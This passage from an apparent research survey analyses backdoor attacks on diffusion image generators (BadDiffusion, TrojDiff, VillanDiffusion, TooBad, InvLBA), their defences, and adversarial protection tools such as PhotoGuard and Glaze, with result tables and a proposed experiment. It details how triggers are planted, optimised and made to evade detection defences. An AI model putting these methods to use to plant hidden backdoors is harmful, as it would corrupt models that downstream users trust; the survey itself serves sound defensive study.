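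Trigger size also affected the error. With the hat as target, a grey box 18 pixels wide gave an error of 0.013, and one 4 pixels wide gave 0.233, almost the same as no attack. This fits the cloud picture, since a smaller box shifts fewer numbers and so leaves the two clouds closer together. If a 14-pixel box has a D of 10, a 4-pixel box with the same shift per number has a D of about 2.9. But stop-sign triggers of different sizes showed no steady trend, so distance alone can't explain the effect of trigger size.

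The attack also worked on a model trained on CelebA-HQ to generate faces of 256 by 256 pixels, with a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. The error fell from 0.385 for the clean model to 0.003 at a 20% poison rate and 0.00002 at 50%, and FID improved slightly, from 8.4 to about 7.5. With the grey box as the trigger and the hat as the target, the error was still 0.066 at 20% and fell to 0.001 only at 30%. Each CelebA-HQ result comes from a single run.

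### TrojDiff's wider range of targets

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, shrink the noise as well as shifting it. Their triggered noise is

(1 − γ) δ + γ ε

where δ is the trigger picture and γ sets how much of the array is random. One trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty, blended over the whole array with γ = 0.6. The other is a white patch in the bottom right corner, where γ is 0.1 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else.

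The experiments fine-tuned clean models for 100,000 training steps and tested three kinds of target: a class the model already generates, a class from another dataset, and a single fixed image. The CIFAR-10 results below list the blended trigger first and the patch trigger second.

| Target | Measure | Ancestral sampling | Deterministic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | Classified as a horse | 90.1%, 79.3% | 87.3%, 81.5% |
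| Handwritten 8s | Classified as an 8 | 99.3%, 99.8% | 97.6%, 98.7% |
| Mickey Mouse | Mean squared error | 0.00001, 0.00002 | 0.00002, 0.00006 |

The classifier recognises only 90% of real test photographs of horses, so 90.1% is about the best possible score on this measure. The digit result is more impressive because, as with BAAAN on GANs, a model that generates photographs also learns to generate varied digits on demand.

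To test stealth, Chen and colleagues compared the backdoored models with a proper control, a clean model given the same extra training. With ancestral sampling, the clean model had an FID of 4.60, and the backdoored models ranged from 4.59 to 4.81. With deterministic sampling, the clean model had an FID of 4.25, and the backdoored models ranged from 4.28 to 4.98. On CelebA faces, some backdoored models had a better FID than the clean model, and others had a slightly worse one.

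Results at different values of γ show that the trigger must differ clearly from ordinary noise but keep some randomness. At γ = 0.9, the triggered noise looks too much like ordinary noise, and the success rate for horses fell to 83.4% with ancestral sampling and 79.1% with deterministic sampling. At γ = 0.3, traces of Hello Kitty stayed in the output. Making the patch completely white, with no randomness, left a grey patch in the corner of many pictures, and the share of generated 8s that fell within the range of real ones dropped from 75% to 40%.

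The blended trigger is easy for a defender to catch because it shortens the array. An array that is 60% noise and 40% picture has a typical length of at most 40, compared with 55 for an ordinary draw. The patch changes too few numbers to affect the length noticeably.

A more serious limitation of TrojDiff is that the attacker has to change the software that runs the model, as well as the model and the noise. The denoiser learns to return only the true noise, with nothing added for the trigger, so a modified sampler containing δ and γ subtracts the trigger at each step. An attacker with that much control could instead add a line of code that returns the target image, Mickey Mouse.

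### Why the sampler matters

BadDiffusion does not change the sampler, but it works only with ancestral sampling. In one of Chou and colleagues' tests at a 10% poison rate, the error was 0.009 with ancestral sampling. With DDIM it was 0.128, close to the clean model's 0.148.

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) traced BadDiffusion's failure with DDIM to the sampler's lack of randomness. A deterministic step gives the denoiser's estimate only about half the weight that an ancestral step does. To have the same effect, the estimate must therefore contain about twice as much of the trigger, √(1 − ᾱ_t) r, but a BadDiffusion model has learned to supply only half that amount. VillanDiffusion adds a setting to the loss so that the attacker can train for either kind of sampler.

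With a stop sign as trigger, a hat as target and a poison rate of 20%, BadDiffusion had an error of about 0.235 on all four deterministic samplers in the comparison. VillanDiffusion's correction reduced the error to 0.0001 or less.

DDIM's η setting controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds back. Sampling is deterministic at η = 0 and about as random as ancestral sampling at η = 1. This table gives the error for the same trigger and target as η rises.

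| η | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

(The main text of the VillanDiffusion paper describes BadDiffusion's result the wrong way round. The numbers and the theory both agree with the table.)

The attacker therefore has to guess which sampler the victim will use. At η = 0.8 neither attack works well. A user with a suspect model could switch samplers as a simple precaution, but in this test the VillanDiffusion model's ordinary pictures also got worse, with FID rising from 10.5 at η = 0 to 18.2 at η = 1. An attacker might respond by training one trigger for each kind of sampler.

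### One formula for the three attacks

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, write the noising process behind all these attacks as

x̂_t = a(t) × target + b(t) × noise + c(t) × trigger

The trigger schedule c(t) sets how much of the trigger is present at each step. It is always zero in ordinary training.

| Attack | a(t) | b(t) | c(t) | Sampler that the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1 − ᾱ_t) | 1 − √ᾱ_t | Standard ancestral sampler |
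| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | γ√(1 − ᾱ_t) | (1 − γ)√(1 − ᾱ_t) | The attacker's own |
| VillanDiffusion | As in the clean model | As in the clean model | Any schedule from 0 to 1 | Standard sampler of the kind the attacker trained for |

TrojDiff's schedule introduces the trigger much earlier than BadDiffusion's. Apart from the factor 1 − γ, it matches an expression that appears by mistake in the BadDiffusion paper.

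The idea behind the GAN attacks clearly carries over to diffusion models, which can produce a hidden target from special starting noise and still generate normal pictures from ordinary noise. The attacks' two aims also carry over, since VillanDiffusion's loss is a weighted sum of a term for ordinary behaviour and a term for the target, much like the loss that Rawat and colleagues used for GANs.

The training method had to change for diffusion models. All three diffusion attacks retrain the denoiser one step at a time, along a path from the target to the trigger, and never compare a finished picture with the target. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why BAAAN is hard to reuse. The first is a real obstacle, because diffusion training never pairs an initial noise with a finished picture. The second is that the noise should stay roughly between −1 and 1, and adding a trigger would change that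 range. This reason is much less convincing, because about a third of standard normal numbers already fall outside that range.

### Latent diffusion takes far more poisoning

VillanDiffusion also attacked a latent diffusion model that generates faces. The attack took 2,000 epochs of fine-tuning and very high poison rates. These are the errors with UniPC, one of the deterministic samplers.

| Poison rate | Glasses to cat | Stop sign to hat |
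|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.384 | 0.251 |
| 30% | 0.384 | 0.251 |
| 50% | 0.383 | 0.251 |
| 70% | 0.372 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

At 50% the attack had no visible effect, although 20% is enough for a model that works directly on small photographs. At 90% it worked for both pairs, and FID stayed close to the clean model's 23.4. So a latent diffusion model can carry a noise trigger, but the attacker needs a much higher percentage to plant it.

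Score-based models were also more resistant. In VillanDiffusion, their error for the hat stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 at every poison rate from 5% to 30%, which suggests that the trigger often failed.

A high poison rate is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because all these attacks change the training loss as well as the data. The attacker must therefore run the training and can choose any rate. The rate would matter much more to someone who could only add poisoned images to another developer's dataset, but adding images alone would not plant these backdoors.

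None of these experiments settles whether a noise trigger can override a user's prompt, which is the hardest case. VillanDiffusion includes a loss for this case, but its experiments on Stable Diffusion use words added to the prompt as triggers.

### Choosing a better trigger

The early attacks used hand-picked triggers, such as a stop sign. According to Truong and Le, UIBDiffusion (2025) replaced these with a nearly invisible pattern, which it finds using an image classifier and plants using VillanDiffusion's method. They say this mainly makes the attack harder to notice, and that the attack still needs a fairly high poison rate.

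TooBad, which Truong and Le released in June 2026, looks for a trigger that the clean model already half obeys. The search leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the trigger:

1. Draw random noise, add the current trigger, and run the clean model down to a randomly chosen step.
2. Mix the target with the same noise, in the proportions that ordinary training would use at that step.
3. Adjust the trigger to reduce the squared difference between the two arrays.
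4. Cap the size of every number in the trigger, keep only the largest few, and set the rest to zero. Then repeat.

Up to this point, TooBad is an inference-time attack, and the model has less to learn in the backdoor training that follows. The attacker can run the search on a different diffusion model from the one they plan to alter.

On CIFAR-10, Truong and Le report a success rate above 85% with a poison rate of 0.5%, or about 250 of the 50,000 training images. Earlier attacks typically needed 10%. At a 5% poison rate, the success rate was nearly 100% after three to five epochs. They say attacks usually need 30 to 50 epochs and twice the poison rate. For an attacker who already controls the training, the shorter training time probably matters more than the lower poison rate.

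BadRSSD attacks the representation layer of a self-supervised diffusion model (one trained without labels). It is related to the noise-trigger attacks but differs in kind, because it corrupts how the model represents an image.

### Clipping at every step

Chou and colleagues found the first defence against BadDiffusion by accident. At every sampling step, they clipped the estimate of the finished picture to the valid brightness range, −1 to 1, and this disabled the backdoor. With the grey box as the trigger, the hat as the target and a 20% poison rate, the error between the output and the target rose from 0.00001 to 0.109, while FID hardly changed.

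They suspected that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and left the mechanism for later work. The formulas above suggest one. Inserting BadDiffusion's noise estimate into the formula for the finished picture gives approximately

y + ((1 − √ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t)) r

At the first step of generation, the factor in front of r is about 77, so the attack depends on an estimate far outside the valid range. Clipping removes nearly all of that estimate. A clean model's estimates mostly stay within the range, so clipping has little effect on them.

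For the version for deterministic samplers, the same calculation gives y − (1 − √ᾱ_t) r. This differs from the target y by at most the trigger r, so clipping removes much less.

Chou and colleagues found that clipping fails against VillanDiffusion on most deterministic samplers. With UniPC and a 20% poison rate, the backdoored model still reproduced the target image of a hat with an error of only 0.006, while clipping raised its FID from 9.0 to 110.8. But clipping also raised a clean model's FID to 185. They describe clipping every latent, which would ruin the pictures from any model if it means clipping the noisy arrays themselves. The backdoor's survival still counts against clipping as a defence, but the damage to ordinary pictures may come from how they applied it.

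### Recovering the trigger

Other defences try to reconstruct what the attacker hid. Chou and colleagues adapted Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a method for classifiers that perturbs a model's weights in the hope that a backdoored model will start producing its target. They call the method unstable. It sometimes came close to recovering the target, but raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 could ruin the result, and in one run the recovered image turned black.

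Later methods search for the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) places TERD, PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse in this group. Once the defender has a candidate trigger, these methods analyse the model's distributions, prune the model or retrain it. According to the paper, Elijah removes a backdoor by retraining the model using the distribution shift that the trigger causes.

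Defenders have more evidence to use here than with a single GAN code, because they can search for a pattern that has the same effect on many random draws. BadDiffusion can also be detected at the first step, where its denoiser returns only about half of the added pattern, whereas an ideal clean denoiser treats nearly everything in the array as noise and returns the whole pattern. Defenders can use both clues without guessing the target. The second clue disappears if the attacker trained for a deterministic sampler, because the backdoored denoiser then also returns the whole pattern.

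Even after a defender recovers a trigger, repairing the model may harm it. Wang and colleagues warn that pruning, editing and retraining can noticeably reduce the quality of ordinary pictures. Truong and Le, who also developed PureDiffusion, report that TooBad easily evades leading defences. TooBad limits its trigger so that the triggered noise looks like ordinary noise, which should defeat simple checks on the incoming noise.

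### Watching the noise estimates

Backdoor Sentinel compares the denoiser's noise estimates at neighbouring steps. The estimates change smoothly with a clean input, but in the attacks that Wang and colleagues studied, a triggered input produced a sudden jump at certain steps. An auditor needs only a log of the estimates and about 500 clean samples for comparison, so the model's owner can keep the weights private. The owner can then retrain the model at just the steps where the jumps occur.

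Wang and colleagues report that, across five attacks, detection accuracy was 11% better on average than with earlier methods, and the repair disabled 98.5% of triggered samples with a mild loss of quality.

These results are encouraging for prompt triggers but may not extend to noise triggers. Wang and colleagues define the test for prompts, and the repair relies on rewording a suspicious prompt. There is also no obvious reason for a noise trigger to cause a jump. In BadDiffusion, the attacker trains the model to follow a smooth path to the wrong picture, and the share of r in the estimate changes by less than one percentage point per step over the full 1,000 steps.

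Attack and defence results are hard to rank across papers. TrojDiff's clean CIFAR-10 model has an FID of 3.2, while BadDiffusion's has an FID of 14.8. The papers also use different triggers, targets, samplers and measures of success. Researchers can compare the methods under the same conditions with BackdoorDM, the benchmark from Lin and colleagues. A useful comparison of noise triggers would also have to vary the sampler, since an attack that looks almost perfect with one sampler can fail completely with another.

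## Experiments that carry GAN and VAE attacks into diffusion systems

A latent diffusion model contains a complete VAE, so an attack that steers a VAE through its input image needs little change to reach one. The opportunity arises when a user asks the model to edit a photograph:

1. The VAE's encoder turns the photograph into a code.
2. The program adds noise to the code, but not enough to erase it.
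3. The denoiser removes the noise, guided by the user's prompt.
4. The VAE's decoder turns the result into the edited picture.

A change to the photograph too small to notice can greatly change the latent code the encoder produces, and the remaining steps then edit the wrong code. This attack can't affect someone who generates a picture from a prompt alone, because the encoder never runs.

### Moving the code to spoil an edit

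The people who use this attack are mostly trying to protect pictures. Tools such as PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze add a faint pattern to a photograph or artwork so that nobody can edit or imitate it with Stable Diffusion. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, describe how several of them work. PhotoGuard looks for the pattern δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖²

where E is the encoder, x is the photograph and y is an unrelated picture. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. This is close to the attack by Tabacof and colleagues on ordinary VAEs, with a plain distance between codes in place of the KL divergence. Another tool, AdvDM, runs the photograph through the encoder and looks for the pattern that makes the denoiser's noise estimates as bad as possible.

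*A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) reports that its attack needs minimal knowledge of the target model and gets better results than earlier methods with less computing time and memory.

Protection usually moves a picture's latent code only part of the way toward that of a different picture. *VOID* (2026) examined 24 protection methods using the VAE from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and found that the codes of protected pictures still carried the original identity. An edit can therefore be badly damaged even though the model has not encoded the photograph as a different one.

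### Diffusion models without an encoder

To see what happens when there is no encoder to attack, Xue and Chen compared latent diffusion models with pixel-space models, which add and remove noise directly on the picture. For each model, they searched for the pattern that most disturbed the denoiser, added it to the pictures, edited the altered pictures, and measured the FID of the results. The table gives the FID for clean pictures and for pictures whose pixels were each changed by at most 4/255 or 16/255 of the brightness range.

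| Model | Works on | Clean | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | VAE codes | 44 | 114 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | VAE codes | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT-256 | VAE codes | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

The gap is enormous, though some of the comparisons are unequal. DeepFloyd's second stage takes a small copy of the picture as a guide, and Xue and Chen left that copy unaltered, which must have helped it. The fairest pair is DiT-256 and Guided Diffusion, since both learned from ImageNet and make pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. The attack raised DiT's FID by 89 and Guided Diffusion's by 1. (Guided Diffusion's edits did change a little, because their structural similarity to the original pictures fell from 0.66 to 0.57.)

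Xue and Chen blame the encoder. They cite earlier measurements in which a change to the picture became up to ten times as large in the latent code. A pixel-space denoiser receives the change at its original size, mixed with random noise that it is trained to remove. If an edit starts at step 300 of 1,000 with the usual beta schedule, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.78, while a change of 16/255 of the pixel range has shrunk to 0.08 on the same scale.

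They also used a pixel-space model to clean protected pictures by adding a little noise and removing it again. AdvDM's protection had raised the FID of edits from 166 to 297, and cleaning lowered it to 161. Cleaning with a latent diffusion model instead left the FID at 300. Protection tools still have this weakness in late 2026. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) reports that methods that regenerate a picture, such as noisy upscaling, remove most of the protection from every tool tested, including the one the paper introduces.

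Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, removed the encoder from the attack in a different way. They kept Stable Diffusion but altered the codes directly, then fine-tuned the model on them. This attack was much weaker than altering the photographs, though it should have worked at least as well if the denoiser were the weak part. The altered codes decoded to pictures in an odd style, and the fine-tuned model produced pictures in much the same style, without the breakdown that attacks through the encoder cause. The experiment was small, and the evidence is a set of example pictures.

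### The study that blames the denoiser

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*. They attacked eight parts of Stable Diffusion v1.5 in turn, each time looking for the change to the photograph that moved that part's output furthest from its usual value. They then scored how well the edited pictures matched the prompt.

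The score was 34.74 with clean photographs. Attacking the encoder lowered it only to 33.82, while attacking the denoiser's ResNet blocks, the convolutional layers that perform much of its computation, lowered it to 29.89. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the denoising process is the most vulnerable part of the model.

The design supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. All of these attacks change the photograph, which then passes through the encoder, so a search aimed at the ResNet blocks can still exploit the encoder's tendency to magnify small changes. The experiment compares attack targets, whereas Yang and colleagues compared an attack that could use the encoder with one that couldn't, so both results can be true. Xue and Chen's own attack on Stable Diffusion also targeted the denoiser through the encoder, and it worked very well.

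The encoder attack in the 2023 study was also surprisingly weak. Edited pictures had an FID of 172.5 under the attack, compared with 167.9 for clean photographs and 179.0 for photographs with random noise added. PhotoGuard also attacks the encoder, but in Xue and Chen's tests it raised FID from 166 to 375, more than AdvDM did. One difference is that PhotoGuard moves the code towards a chosen picture, while Zhang and colleagues only moved it away from the original. The type of edit matters too. When the task was to repaint part of a picture, attacking the encoder lowered the prompt score to 33.04, slightly below the 33.44 from attacking the ResNet blocks.

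The design differences explain most of the conflict, but the denoiser can still be attacked. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked pixel-space models by targeting features inside the denoiser. Their conference poster gives a likely reason why their result differs from Xue and Chen's. Pixel-space models resist changes made pixel by pixel, but remain susceptible to changes at the level of what a viewer perceives. Shih and colleagues used a separate VAE to find those changes, although the models they attacked have no encoder of their own.

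Yang and colleagues managed a milder attack on pixel-space models. Their method, AntiPure, disturbs the fine detail in a picture as such a model cleans it. After pictures of celebrity faces were cleaned and a model was fine-tuned on them, the faces it generated had a similarity score of 0.61 with the real person, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. Yang and colleagues don't think this kind of attack can distort the overall structure of a face.

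### Why this says little about backdoors

These experiments measure how a clean denoiser responds to a pattern it was never trained to recognise. None of them plants a backdoor, because the editing attacks don't change the model's weights and the attacks that spoil fine-tuning have no trigger.

A backdoor attacker can teach it to recognise one. In the example above, each pixel changed by only about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, but small shifts add up here as they do in noise triggers. Across the 12,288 numbers in a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture, they put the altered pictures about 11 standard deviations from the unaltered ones.

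The experiments with noise triggers suggest the opposite, because a latent diffusion model needed a much higher poison rate than pixel-space models did. The comparison is loose, since those studies used different training methods and data, but Xue and Chen's result still does not show that pixel-space models are hard to backdoor.

### Retraining the encoder

If the encoder is the weak part, retraining it should help. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, did this with a method called SRL-VAE, which leaves both the denoiser and the decoder unchanged. At each step of training, the program does the following:

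1. It finds a change of at most 8/255 per pixel that makes the VAE reconstruct a picture as badly as possible.
2. It adjusts the encoder so that the altered picture decodes to the original.
3. It penalises the encoder for giving unaltered pictures codes that differ from their old ones.

The penalty is there because the existing denoiser was trained on the old codes. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures. Lee and colleagues then edited 100 photographs with and without protection, and used FID to measure how much the two sets of edits differed.

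| Protection tool | FID, standard encoder | FID, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

All three tools lost much of their effect, and the quality of ordinary images changed little. On photographs from MS COCO, the FID of reconstructions improved from 8.8 to 7.9, while a measure of perceived difference worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the penalty, FID rose to 15.5.

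The weight of the penalty sets a trade-off between reconstruction quality for protected pictures and for ordinary ones. For pictures protected by PhotoGuard, reconstructions had an FID of 109.5 with the standard encoder, which fell to 75.9 with a weight of 0.1, 28.5 with 0.01 and 19.9 with 0.001. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01 to keep ordinary pictures close to their previous quality.

The SRL-VAE paper describes its method as the first adversarial training method for VAEs, although Lu and Chen had already trained autoencoder decoders against attacked codes in 2023. A harder test would use a protection pattern designed against the retrained encoder. Artists who rely on Glaze to protect their work would see SRL-VAE as an attack on that protection rather than a defence.

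### Backdoors in the VAE itself

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, planted a backdoor in the VAE encoders of latent diffusion models to defeat watermark detection, not to change what the models generate. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* describes GuardDoor, a related idea with a protective purpose, in which the company that provides a model builds a response to protected images into its encoder.

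These experiments are the closest diffusion counterparts to Rawat and colleagues' VAE experiment, but they alter the encoder instead of the decoder. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a backdoored decoder for a latent diffusion model.

### VagueGAN's edge maps

Only Faisal and Jhuma, who developed the VagueGAN attack, explicitly claim that a backdoor transferred from a GAN to a diffusion model. They call their work the first systematic study of such transfer, but their corner-square test gave no good evidence that the GAN had a backdoor to transfer.

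In the transfer experiment, the altered GAN produced a picture from a single source image, and a program reduced that picture to an edge map, a drawing of its outlines. Stable Diffusion then produced a new picture from the edge map and a prompt such as "A wolf bird," using ControlNet, an add-on that makes it follow a drawing. Faisal and Jhuma report that the poisoned signal survived in the new picture.

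Stable Diffusion's weights never changed, and its input contained no secret code. ControlNet guided its output with an edge map, as it is designed to do. If the GAN's picture contains an unusual line, that line can appear in the edge map and then in the final picture, just as it would if someone had added it with a pencil. An image feature persisted through two programs, which is different from a latent backdoor transferring between them.

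Even that weaker finding is uncertain, because Faisal and Jhuma show example pictures but don't measure the transfer. They also used different edge detectors, Canny for the clean pictures and a Laplacian filter for the poisoned ones. These detectors produce different drawings from the same picture, which could explain the visible differences, including the finer detail that Faisal and Jhuma admire in the poisoned versions.

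The paper also describes its data inconsistently. Most of it says the GAN was trained on one image, but the experimental setup section lists CelebA and part of CIFAR-10.

The stealth test flagged the 10% of training samples that the discriminator scored as most unusual. Of those, 30% were poisoned, and the test caught 10.5% of all poisoned samples. Because the poison rate was 30%, picking samples at random would give almost exactly the same figures. The poisoned samples may have been well hidden or, more simply, the poisoning may have had almost no effect.

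A fair version of this experiment would run images from a clean and a poisoned GAN through the same edge detector, use the same prompt and initial noise for both, and measure the difference over many images. It still wouldn't test whether a diffusion model can carry a GAN-style backdoor, because the diffusion model would be clean.

### A trigger inside Stable Diffusion's latents

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents InvLBA, an attack that puts a trigger into a diffusion model's latents. In the paper's scenario, a developer has too few photographs to train an image classifier and uses Stable Diffusion to make more. The attacker tampers with some of the generated pictures so that the classifier learns a backdoor.

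The attacker interferes partway through denoising, when the rough content of the picture is in place, by rescaling and shifting the numbers in the noisy array by amounts learned in advance. Stable Diffusion then finishes the picture as usual. Every poisoned picture gets the same scaling and shift, with a limit on the size of the change. The pictures also keep their correct labels, so a person checking the dataset sees nothing wrong. When 20 people tried to pick the poisoned picture out of groups of five, they failed 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing.

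Across six datasets, the trigger made the finished classifiers choose the attacker's class 71.7% of the time on average, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The rate was 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10 and 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car. The best earlier method averaged 25%.

InvLBA has more in common with the smile vector in *LatentPoison* than with the GAN backdoors. It trains only the trigger and leaves the weights of Stable Diffusion unchanged, and the backdoor ends up in the classifier.

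It does show that a fixed change to the noisy latent array survived the remaining denoising steps and the VAE's decoder well enough for another network to learn it, even though people couldn't see it. But the attacker made that change partway through denoising, whereas someone who supplies only the initial noise has to get a signal through every step.

In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that changing only the initial latent is "ill-suited to the iterative nature of the diffusion process". They used already trained diffusion models to generate images that fool classifiers, so they could not train the denoiser to preserve the change. A backdoor attacker alters the weights so that the denoiser does preserve it.

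### The missing experiment

The direct test would apply ReD or ReX, which Rawat and colleagues used on GANs, unchanged to a complete deterministic diffusion sampler. The altered model would learn to turn one secret noise array into a target and to match the clean model's finished images on all other noise arrays. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion don't test this, because their training never compares finished images.

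Running the test once would show whether the method can work. If it fails, the researchers would need to change one feature at a time, keeping the target and training data the same, to find out why.

| Feature to change | What a worse result would suggest |
|---|---|
| From one denoising step to 50 | Repeated use of the same weights is the obstacle |
| From a small noise array to a large one | The size of the latent is the obstacle |
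| From deterministic to ancestral sampling | Fresh noise washes out the trigger |
| From no prompt to many different prompts | Text overrides the trigger |

With one step and no prompt, the diffusion model is nearly a GAN generator, so it would be surprising if ReD failed there. The last row is the most relevant to the argument by Pan and colleagues. These experiments could use the same measurements as the GAN experiments (target distortion for fidelity and expected distortion for stealth), which would let readers compare the two kinds of model.

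ReX would probably be harder to apply to a diffusion model than to a GAN. Its added units must output almost nothing on ordinary input, and in a 50-step sampler they would process 50 different arrays for every picture, so small errors at each step could add up.

A test on the decoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE would take much less computation. The decoder makes a picture in a single pass, so ReD and ReX could run on it unchanged, but the researchers would need to take their ordinary codes from the denoiser instead of sampling them from a normal distribution. The backdoor would probably work, as it did in a much smaller decoder. Getting the denoiser to produce the trigger code accurately enough to activate the backdoor is harder, and a test of the decoder alone would not show whether that is possible.
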